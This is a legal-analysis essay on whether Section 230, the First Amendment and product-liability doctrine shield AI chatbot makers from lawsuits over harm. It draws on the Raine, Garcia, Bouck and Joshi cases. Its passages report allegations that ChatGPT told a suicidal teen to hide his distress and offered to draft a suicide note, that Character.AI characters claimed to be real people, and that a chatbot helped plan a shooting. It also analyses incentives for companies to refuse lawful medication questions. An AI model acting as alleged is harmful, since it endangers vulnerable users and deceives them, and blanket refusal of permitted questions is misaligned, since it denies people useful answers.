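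Moderating users' posts had weakened Prodigy's defense, which gave other services a reason not to look at what their users wrote. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty. One part protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Subsection (c)(1), the part that matters most in litigation, applies whether or not a service moderates. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider."

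Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone tells it that a post is false. The court reasoned that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about. The immunity therefore doesn't depend on how careful the service is, but the victim can still sue the person who wrote the post.

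### Taking a chatbot's reply through the test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, grants Section 230 immunity only if three conditions are met. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information.

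Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he feels like a burden, it advises him not to tell his mother, and his family later sues. OpenAI easily passes the first step, because the statute covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. The second step depends on how the family frames its claim. If they argue that OpenAI should have stopped that reply from reaching him, they are treating it much like a publisher, but if they argue that it should have checked his age, they probably aren't.

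OpenAI has the most trouble with the third step. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information." The user wrote his own message, but the model generated the reply using parameters that OpenAI set through training. On a plain reading, OpenAI was at least partly responsible for creating the reply, and partial responsibility is enough to lose the immunity.

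Courts do not treat every kind of involvement with content as helping to develop it. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content because it had contributed materially to what made that content unlawful. The site kept its immunity for an open comment box, where users could write whatever they liked. Under this "material contribution" test, a service can format, sort or display illegal content without losing its immunity, as long as it did not help make the content illegal.

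The test could give different results for different allegations in the Raines' case. If ChatGPT repeated information about suicide methods from a web page, OpenAI could argue that the page's author provided it. It would be much harder to argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's alleged offer to draft Adam's suicide note.

### The debate over generated text

Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that they opposed extending the immunity to AI chatbots, according to Brown Political Review. GZERO Media noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same year that chatbots would not be protected, while asking questions during a Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations. These statements do not bind courts, and judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it.

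*Authorbots* (2023), by the law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu, argues instead that Section 230 is likely to protect the makers of services like ChatGPT in many cases. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology industry group, also argued that year that the statute should protect them. Supporters of immunity make two main arguments, one about training data and search results and the other about users' prompts.

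The first argument is that a chatbot processes other people's information, as a search engine does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search preview placed a man's name directly after words about indecency with a child from an unrelated case. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune, even though its software had created the misleading combination. A chatbot that summarizes web pages also selects and condenses material automatically.

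But Google's preview reproduced words from the source, while a chatbot can state something that no source contains. A Munich court relied on this difference when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited pages did. The court classified the summaries as Google's own content, according to Glyn Moody at Techdirt. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling is useful here only for its analysis of who composed the text.

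Companies could also argue that all of a model's output is a remix of its training data. A Daily Journal commentary on defamation by chatbots argues that this defense should fail if the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human speech, too, rearranges words the speaker has encountered. If remixing were enough for immunity, people would not count as the authors of their own speech either.

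The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter contend that a generative tool is neutral because its output depends on the user's prompt and it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. This argument is more persuasive when a user asks for a specific harmful text and then publishes it than when a user mentions distress and the chatbot introduces the harmful suggestion.

### The closest ruling so far

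A federal judge considered the argument about prompts in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, which include Advantage+ Creative, a generative AI tool that alters images and writes new versions of an ad's text. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

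In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Seeborg describes an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that, along with new lines, including one promising "steady weekly income with our proven system." Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without the scammers' "inspiration," but concluded that the language was "still the creation of Meta." According to Tushnet's summary of the distinction in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a service may structure the information its users provide but may not create the information itself.

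Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same day. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms spread scam ads to more people, but he held that Section 230 covers such amplification when the scammers wrote the ads. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests a reading of *Bouck* that would matter greatly for chatbots, in which the statute covers material a model repeats verbatim from its index or from the user, but not anything new.

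*Bouck* is only a trial court's ruling on allegations it had to assume were true, and other trial judges do not have to follow it. Meta also won the case in June. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped create the false ads, but Seeborg held that this theory made their case a securities suit, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. But Seeborg is also hearing the federal case over a murder-suicide linked to ChatGPT, so he could apply his reasoning on immunity to a chatbot. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which argues for extending Section 230 to generative AI, points to *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a judge in the same federal district held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. *Ryan* is compatible with *Bouck* because X's users had written the posts in dispute.

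No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes to its user. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) described the question as open in January. A lawsuit against xAI by three Tennessee teenagers could test it. They allege that the company's chatbot, Grok, turned photos of them into sexual images, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). xAI could argue that a user supplied both the photo and the request, which would give it a better argument about prompts than OpenAI has in *Raine*.

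Rulings are lacking partly because companies have often relied on other defenses. Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss *Garcia* mainly on the First Amendment. The company did not invoke Section 230, according to AI Standard of Care, an unsigned online guide. The settlement ended any chance of a ruling in that case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's defamation suit, OpenAI could have invoked the statute but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The institute sees this as a way of avoiding a damaging precedent. A company may also find it awkward to argue both that a chatbot's words are the company's own protected speech and that someone else provided them.

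In *Raine*, OpenAI has pleaded the defense, but no judge has ruled on it.

### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 at the second step, by suing over something other than publication. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a high-speed car crash that killed their sons. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and the parents alleged that it encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the claim rested on Snap's duty as a product designer. Snap could have met that duty by changing the filter, without monitoring or removing users' posts.

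In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, went further and held that TikTok's recommendation of a video made by someone else was TikTok's own expression. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. But Seeborg treated similar algorithms as neutral tools in *Suddeth*. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes the disagreement among the appeals courts as unresolved.

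The largest test of claims about design is the litigation over social media addiction. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles manages the California state cases as JCCP 5255, under the same procedure as the ChatGPT cases. In October 2023, she rejected the platforms' argument that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' claims entirely, but in July 2024 she ruled that the statute prevented the plaintiffs from basing liability on certain features.

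Meta and Google raised the defense again before the first trial, which concerned a young woman identified as K.G.M. Meta argued that "infinite scroll," which loads new posts as a user reaches the bottom of the screen, had merely led her to other people's content. In her November 5, 2025 order (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025), Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm even if it works by keeping someone watching harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the features or the content had caused her injuries. Kuhl also quoted an earlier California decision that said courts do not grant immunity merely because the injury would not have happened without third-party content.

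On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it against Meta. It also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

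Meta then argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl rejected this on June 9 and denied both companies a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that the jurors had heard repeated instructions not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that YouTube was appealing. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the verdict yet.

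The verdict helps chatbot plaintiffs less than it might seem. Infinite scroll works much the same way whatever the posts contain, so a jury can assess it without considering the posts. The Raines' case depends heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to Adam. If a court held that Section 230 covered those words, the family could still sue over features such as memory and the lack of age verification, but a jury might have to ignore the most damaging evidence. The family's better argument is that OpenAI created the words, which social media plaintiffs usually cannot argue about platforms because other users wrote the posts.

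### Losing the right to an early appeal

Section 230 is valuable to companies partly because it can end a case before discovery. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reduced that value in an appeal by Meta and TikTok from the parallel federal cases. It held that the statute is a defense to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. A defendant claiming immunity from suit can usually appeal at once if a trial judge rejects the claim, while other defendants generally have to wait until the case ends. According to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026), the ruling let about 2,400 suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 applies to them.

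Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argues that the court removed the most useful part of the law. He quotes the *Roommates.com* opinion's warning that without immunity in close cases, websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites." He also reads the clause that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law as a bar on the lawsuit itself. The Ninth Circuit treated that clause as overlapping with the next one, which bars liability.

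Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, as Meta did successfully in *Suddeth*. If the judge refuses, a company in a western federal court now has to go through discovery, and possibly a trial, before it can appeal. The ruling would apply to the murder-suicide case before Seeborg, but it does not govern appeals in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, which are in state court.

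### Immunity and the reasons to take care

When a user writes a harmful post, Section 230 protects the service but leaves the user liable. If a chatbot's maker had the same immunity for generated text, plaintiffs would often have nobody to sue. In a suicide case, the argument that users supply the content through their prompts would make the person who died the legal source of the words that harmed him.

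Full immunity would also apply regardless of how much care a company took. The hypothetical company from the first section would owe nothing whether or not it adopted the $10 million safeguard, so the prospect of damages would give it no reason to do so.

Denying immunity for generated text would not, by itself, recreate the problem in *Prodigy*, where screening content exposed the service to liability. A company responsible for its chatbot's replies is responsible whether or not it screens them, so screening can reduce the harm it is liable for without creating the liability. Adding a crisis line to a reply also would not count against the company under the material contribution test, because it does nothing to make the reply unlawful.

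Screening can still count against a company by showing what it knew. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it had not known about the fraud because automated systems had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding" and held that if the preposterous ads had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Goldman criticizes him for skipping the difficult question of when a company knows what its software has processed. If other judges applied the same reasoning to systems like the one that flagged Adam's messages, companies would have even more reason not to monitor.

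Supporters of immunity reply that liability also has drawbacks. Masnick worries that litigation is expensive enough, even without a loss, to make websites remove lawful content. There is some precedent for this. When Congress withdrew immunity for certain claims about sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed its entire personals section in the United States. Chatbot makers could similarly stop their products from discussing suicide, medication or abuse. Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher who expected courts to deny immunity to ChatGPT, asked in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) whether the result would favor large companies that can afford big legal teams.

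The comparison with Craigslist is imperfect, because Craigslist could not rewrite its users' ads, while an AI developer can change how its model responds to a topic without banning the topic. The concern about small companies is harder to answer. A startup and OpenAI might face similar costs for depositions and experts in a single case, but only OpenAI could easily pay them. Still, a company that loses on Section 230 may avoid a long case. In *Bouck*, Meta won dismissal less than three months after losing on immunity, although it used a securities-law argument that a chatbot maker sued over a death would not have.

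A rule that gives companies immunity for quotations but not for new text would preserve most of the incentive for safety. If a quarter of the harm that the invented company's safeguard prevents came from quoted web pages, the safeguard would still save $45 million in liability, far more than it costs. But the company could avoid liability by quoting a dangerous forum post instead of generating a more careful summary, so it would have little legal reason to check its sources.

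### Bills to exclude AI

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's protection. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a broader bill to repeal all of Section 230 after two years. Congress has passed neither bill.

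If courts follow *Bouck*, a bill like Hawley's would change few results for chatbots, but it would settle the question sooner and spare families years of argument. The 2023 bill covered claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI, which could also affect services that don't generate content. Read broadly, a social network that used a language model to screen posts, as X did in *Ryan*, could lose its immunity for its users' posts, while a network that did no screening would keep it. A bill limited to material generated by the company's own model would avoid penalizing moderation.

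## The First Amendment: treating chatbot output as protected speech

A company that loses its Section 230 defense because it created the words itself may next argue that the First Amendment protects those words. The amendment bars the government from restricting freedom of speech, including much speech that hurts people. It can apply even when one private party sues another, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for their words is using government power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, and later applied it to a claim for emotional distress.

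A First Amendment win for AI companies would be harder to undo than a Section 230 win, because Congress can amend Section 230 but can't overturn a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute. If the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars these lawsuits, legislators could do little to revive them.

### The motion in *Garcia*

Character Technologies raised this defense on January 24, 2025, when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits.

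The company relied mainly on cases about older media. For decades, courts have dismissed suits that blamed a song, film or game for a suicide or a killing. The company argued that a chatbot deserved the same treatment, writing that "the medium makes no difference" (quoted in Courthouse News).

The First Amendment protects people who want to hear speech as well as those who want to speak. According to Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), the company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted a court order that would make the characters less engaging and less realistic. Calvert notes that this argument lets a court avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators.

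Garcia replied in March that a chatbot's predictive text is not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful (Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025)). She argued that words count as speech only if someone intends to express something, and that language models have no intentions in the human sense.

The plaintiff's lawyers also cited a case about Blackie, a cat trained to make sounds like human speech, according to *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025). Blackie's owners had challenged a business license requirement in Augusta, Georgia, and a federal appeals court refused to consider the cat's free speech rights because he was not a person. Character Technologies answered that this passage of the ruling was a humorous footnote and did not address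 the rights of listeners.

### Songs, books and a murder manual

*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is one of the older cases closest to *Garcia*. John McCollum, a troubled 19-year-old, shot himself after an evening listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and his record company over songs including "Suicide Solution." A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit.

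The parents could have overcome that protection by showing incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating illegal acts only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. The *McCollum* court found that Osbourne's lyrics were not aimed at making listeners kill themselves and did not call for immediate action.

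Chatbot plaintiffs would usually fail this test too. A chatbot might urge a user to act at once, but a family could rarely prove that anyone at the company intended it. If courts treated output as speech and recognized incitement as the only exception, companies would win nearly every suicide case.

But part of the reasoning in *McCollum* helps plaintiffs. The court contrasted Osbourne's records with the radio contest in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The *McCollum* court reasoned that Osbourne's records were different because they involved no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." A chatbot does interact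 with a particular person, adapting each reply to what that person has just written.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on factual errors in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It was concerned that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. The case is a useful precedent for a company whose chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. A chatbot's maker is closer to an author because it is responsible for the system that composes the text.

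The best precedent for plaintiffs is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed many of its instructions murdered three people in Maryland. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue for aiding and abetting murder. It held that the First Amendment does not protect detailed instructions from a publisher that intends to help murderers. Paladin had conceded that intent for the purposes of its motion, and AI companies are unlikely to do the same.

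Courts have also considered whether the First Amendment protects people who encourage suicide in private messages. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not merely encouraging or advising one. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a First Amendment defense and upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he hesitated. So even if a chatbot's words are speech, the First Amendment may not defeat a lawsuit over them, because some courts allow people to be punished for saying similar things.

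### What Judge Conway decided

In May 2025, Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, in an order that Garcia later attached to her Senate testimony (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). People in a lawsuit can normally assert only their own rights, but courts often let sellers defend their customers' rights. Conway compared the company to a beer vendor who had challenged a law against selling to young men.

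The company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and Conway found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." It had compared its characters to those in video games and people on social media, but she said it had to show how a chatbot resembled those media. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot, dialogue and music.

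Conway drew on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had no doubt that a company expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position. She asked whether the same was true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the tool to determine what counted as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case and concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

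Conway's order left open whether chatbot output is speech, although Courthouse News reported that she had said language models are not speech. She also did not decide whether the First Amendment would bar Garcia's claims if it were. The company could have raised the defense again once the two sides had gathered evidence. Her separate ruling that the app was a product covered only defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions" within it.

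Conway's order does not explain why a human choice behind the words should matter if the right belongs to the listener, and the reason is not obvious. Calvert identified this gap in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Barrett was asking whether a company expresses a human choice when software removes other people's posts, whereas Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to receive new text, which Conway had just agreed it could do.

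### The attempt at an early appeal

Character Technologies then asked Conway for permission to appeal without waiting for the case to end. A federal trial judge can allow this when a legal question is debatable and answering it might greatly speed up the case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, filed a brief supporting the request. FIRE (2025) argued that whether chatbot output is speech is a purely legal question and that early rulings on new technology can shape the law for decades. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online*, whose broad reading of Section 230 hundreds of courts later adopted.

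A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado took the opposite view of the First Amendment question. On March 31, before Conway's ruling, it filed a brief for the youth organizations Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that the clinic opposed dismissal partly because judges need evidence to decide First Amendment questions like this one.

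That argument is also a reason against an early appeal. Whether output expresses anyone's ideas may depend on how the company trained the model and how much the user who created a particular character shaped it. Garcia alleged that custom characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, but an appeals court would have had no evidence of this. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

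### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

Much of the disagreement is about whose rights are at stake, which Brown (2026) examines in detail in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. The exchange from the discussion of Section 230 helps show what the answers imply. In this version, a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that he feels like a burden, and it advises him not to tell his mother.

FIRE argues that a model's output is the company's speech because it expresses the choices of the people who select the training material, give feedback and fine-tune the model until it produces what they want. A federal judge in Illinois reasoned similarly in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit over video games, finding that the game's algorithms produced words and images its makers "intended."

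OpenAI says its chatbot told Adam Raine, a teenager, more than 100 times to seek help, so it would hardly claim a reply telling him to hide his distress as its own message. The theory that a chatbot's output is the company's speech fits general policies better. A developer that trains its model to present several views on abortion has made an editorial choice much like a newspaper's. But some policies may not qualify either. The Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct depends partly on whether the audience would see a message, and Brown points out that users might not see one in a limit on sexual conversations.

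FIRE also argues that users express themselves through a chatbot, since the output depends on their requests. This is plausible for a novelist who directs a scene line by line and publishes the result. The boy, however, described how he felt, and the model supplied advice he had not asked for. FIRE's argument would make him the author of that advice. Brown discusses the philosopher Fisher's argument that users do not control enough of the details to be the sole authors of generated text.

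**The listener's interest.** A chatbot's reply might deserve protection because people want to read it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Cass Sunstein, whom Brown cites, bases this view on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The US government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist, and the Supreme Court recognized that this affected the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to hear him, although it upheld the refusal.

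The boy, like many other users, has a strong interest in being able to talk about despair, but a much weaker interest in being told to conceal it. The Supreme Court protects advertisements largely because consumers benefit from the information, and it does not protect misleading ones. A court that protected chatbots for their users' benefit could likewise refuse to protect replies that deceive those users, such as claims by Character.AI's characters to be real people. It could also treat children differently from adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages.

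The Colorado clinic argued that chatbot output is nobody's speech because a model generates it by applying statistical methods to training data, without human intent. The clinic compared the First Amendment to copyright, which does not protect works without a human author. On this view, no person chose the advice the boy received, so ordinary tort law applies.

The same reasoning, however, would remove protection from every other chatbot reply. FIRE asks whether officials could then forbid chatbots to criticize them, or make AI systems erase any mention of the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War. The copyright comparison also has a weakness, because copyright exists to reward authors, while the First Amendment also serves audiences. For instance, nobody can copyright a bare fact, but the government still can't freely stop people from publishing it.

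In principle, a chatbot could also have rights of its own. No party in *Garcia* argued this, and Brown doubts that a system without interests could have any use for rights.

The listener's interest seems the most promising basis for protecting chatbot output. It explains why the government shouldn't control what chatbots tell people about politics, without treating the advice to the boy as a message from OpenAI or from the boy. But it gives companies a weaker defense than they want, because the reply often harmed the same person whose interest justifies protecting it.

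Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that current law favors the companies. Mei argues that the First Amendment applies to AI-generated content and that none of the established exceptions, such as obscenity or fighting words, fits it well, so most of it remains protected despite the harm it does. Mei also argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free flow of information to protecting editorial control, so state rules on how platforms moderate content are likely unconstitutional. Mei is alarmed by this and warns that the First Amendment could become a general veto on regulation.

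However, Mei's main examples are sexual deepfakes and political misinformation, which states have tried to regulate by statute. Damages for careless advice to one person raise a different issue. A therapist can't defeat a malpractice suit by arguing that the treatment was only words, and a court could apply the same principle to a chatbot that acts as a therapist.

### The Florida State University shooting

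OpenAI faces the question in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the suit over the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026, and Law360's summary of the motion emphasizes the company's arguments that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, responded in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

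The widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, which makes *Rice v. Paladin* the obvious precedent. But the *Rice* court relied heavily on Paladin's conceded intention to help murderers, and OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. If that is true, it undermines the claim that OpenAI owed a duty and distinguishes its case from Paladin's. OpenAI could also argue that Paladin published a manual for killers, while information useful to an attacker is often useful to hunters, reporters and crime novelists too.

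The argument about listeners' rights is weaker here than in a suicide case because the widow's husband never used ChatGPT. To rely on its users' rights, OpenAI would have to argue that holding it liable for helping the gunman would keep other people from getting lawful information. That could be true of an answer to a single factual question, but it is less convincing if the chatbot combined many facts into a plan for someone who had revealed his intent.

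### Protecting ideas but not features

The defense's effect on safety depends on how much it covers. If the First Amendment protected all chatbot output, a company could defeat most claims no matter how little care it had taken, because these injuries nearly always involve something a chatbot wrote. A narrower rule would protect the ideas in a reply but let a jury consider features such as age checks, crisis handling and tools that prolong use.

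To see the difference, suppose the hypothetical company from the first section has a $10 million safeguard made up of two $5 million parts, an age check and retraining the model to respond better to distress. Each part prevents $30 million of harm a year, and every injury leads to a claim.

| What the law protects | Yearly saving from the age check, after its cost | Yearly saving from retraining, after its cost |
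|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 million | $25 million |
| Ideas but not features | $25 million | −$5 million |
| All output | −$5 million | −$5 million |

The narrower rule preserves the company's reason to check ages but removes its legal reason to improve what the model writes. This loss is serious because many of the worst allegations in *Garcia* and *Raine* concern the chatbots' words. A court could reduce the loss by treating how a company trains its model as a design choice, but then the rule would protect very little.

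Courts would also have to separate features from ideas, and some judges doubt that this is possible. The *Angelilli* plaintiffs argued that Activision could have fixed its games' harmful features without changing any content. The judge compared this to arguing that authors could be forbidden to end chapters on cliffhangers because moving a chapter heading does not change the book.

The comparison is more persuasive for some features than for others. An age check operates before the chatbot has written anything. A button for reporting a disturbing conversation, which Garcia says Character.AI lacked, also isn't tied to a particular message. Crisis handling is harder to classify. A system that ends conversations about suicide reacts to their subject, so a company could argue that a jury was punishing it for allowing a topic. An order to show a crisis line would add to the conversation without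 removing anything, but the company could object to being forced to deliver a message.

Features that prolong use fall on both sides of the line between design and speech. A chatbot's memory is a technical function, even though it affects what the chatbot writes. Conway counted human mannerisms as design, and Garcia's examples included an ellipsis that imitates typing and characters that write "Uhm." The ellipsis resembles a feature of a messaging app, but hesitant characters are common in fiction.

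Courts could instead protect output unless the company intended to cause harm, which is roughly the standard in incitement law and in *Rice*. Companies would then have another reason not to monitor conversations, because a developer that reviewed dangerous ones and left the model unchanged would give plaintiffs evidence of intent.

### The answers companies would stop giving

The best argument for a broad defense is that liability would lead companies to suppress lawful and useful answers. A federal judge raised a similar concern in *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a case over the killing of a Texas state trooper by a man who had been listening to Tupac Shakur. The judge warned that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. FIRE predicts that AI companies would similarly limit their models to ideas safe enough for the most sensitive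 users.

The economics support this concern. Suppose the company answers a million questions a year about medication doses. Each answer earns it $1 and is worth a further $20 to the person who asked. One answer a year contributes to a death, a loss of $5 million. Altogether, the answers do $16 million more good than harm each year. But if the company has to pay for the death, it loses $4 million a year, so it will refuse to answer. A million questions a year then go unanswered, and the people who asked them are unlikely to sue over a refusal.

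A negligence rule should keep companies from refusing too many questions, because a company would pay only if its answer was careless. In practice, a jury hears about one death in detail and nothing about the many other answers the chatbot gave, so it may find a reasonable answer careless. A company that expects such mistakes will still refuse too often. A First Amendment defense would let a judge dismiss the claim before a jury could make that mistake, which would help users with lawful questions.

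Full protection would secure that advantage, but it would also cover the advice to the 16-year-old. The older cases involved media that could not adapt to their audience. A record company could release a song to everyone or to no one, and Osbourne could not know who was listening. A chatbot can ask why someone wants to know about a dose, and it may already have weeks of messages that suggest the reason. The Raines allege that OpenAI told its model not to ask users what they intended. If a jury could hold a company liable for that instruction but not for providing accurate information about doses, the company would have a reason to let its model ask and less reason to make it refuse everyone.

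## Denying that a chatbot is a product or that its maker owed a duty

A company that loses on Section 230 and the First Amendment can still argue that tort law gives the plaintiff no claim. The strict liability claims fail if a chatbot is not a product, and the negligence claims fail if its maker owed the injured person no duty of care. A judge decides both issues as questions of law, so a company can raise them before discovery.

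Plaintiffs lose less when a court rules that a chatbot is not a product than when it rules that the company owed them no duty. If the chatbot is not a product, they can't use strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, but they can still win by proving negligence. The hypothetical company from the first section would therefore still adopt its $10 million safeguard under a negligence rule, but it would save money by skipping it if it owed no duty.

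Strict liability adds most to negligence law when outsiders can't identify the precaution a company failed to take. In a negligence case, the family has to show what the company should have done differently, which is hard when only the company understands its training methods. California's consumer expectations test doesn't require the family to show that.

### Features, ideas and algorithms

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. The definition also covers things like electricity, if people buy and use them much as they do physical goods, but it excludes services. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service because the company runs it continuously and it responds differently to each customer. The company can also argue that ChatGPT's replies are information, like the contents of the mushroom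 encyclopedia in *Winter*. But courts have sometimes treated information as a product. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court applied strict liability to an aeronautical chart that left out the highest land near an airport.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway distinguished the app from the ideas it conveyed. She let the product liability claims proceed over alleged design defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report disturbing conversations. Garcia also objected to what the characters had written, but Conway reasoned that the alleged defects had made those exchanges possible. Her holding covered only defects in the app, although Garcia's lawyers announced in TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the court had found the language model itself to be a product.

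Judge Kuhl reached the opposite conclusion about social media in October 2023, when she dismissed the product liability claims in the California addiction cases. She concluded that California's two tests for a defective design don't work without a fixed product and a clear purpose. A social media platform adapts to each user, and people want different things from it, whereas everyone who buys a particular lawn mower gets the same machine and expects it to cut grass. She also noted that the plaintiffs accused the companies of deliberately building features to keep minors online, and she thought negligence law was better suited to judging that conduct.

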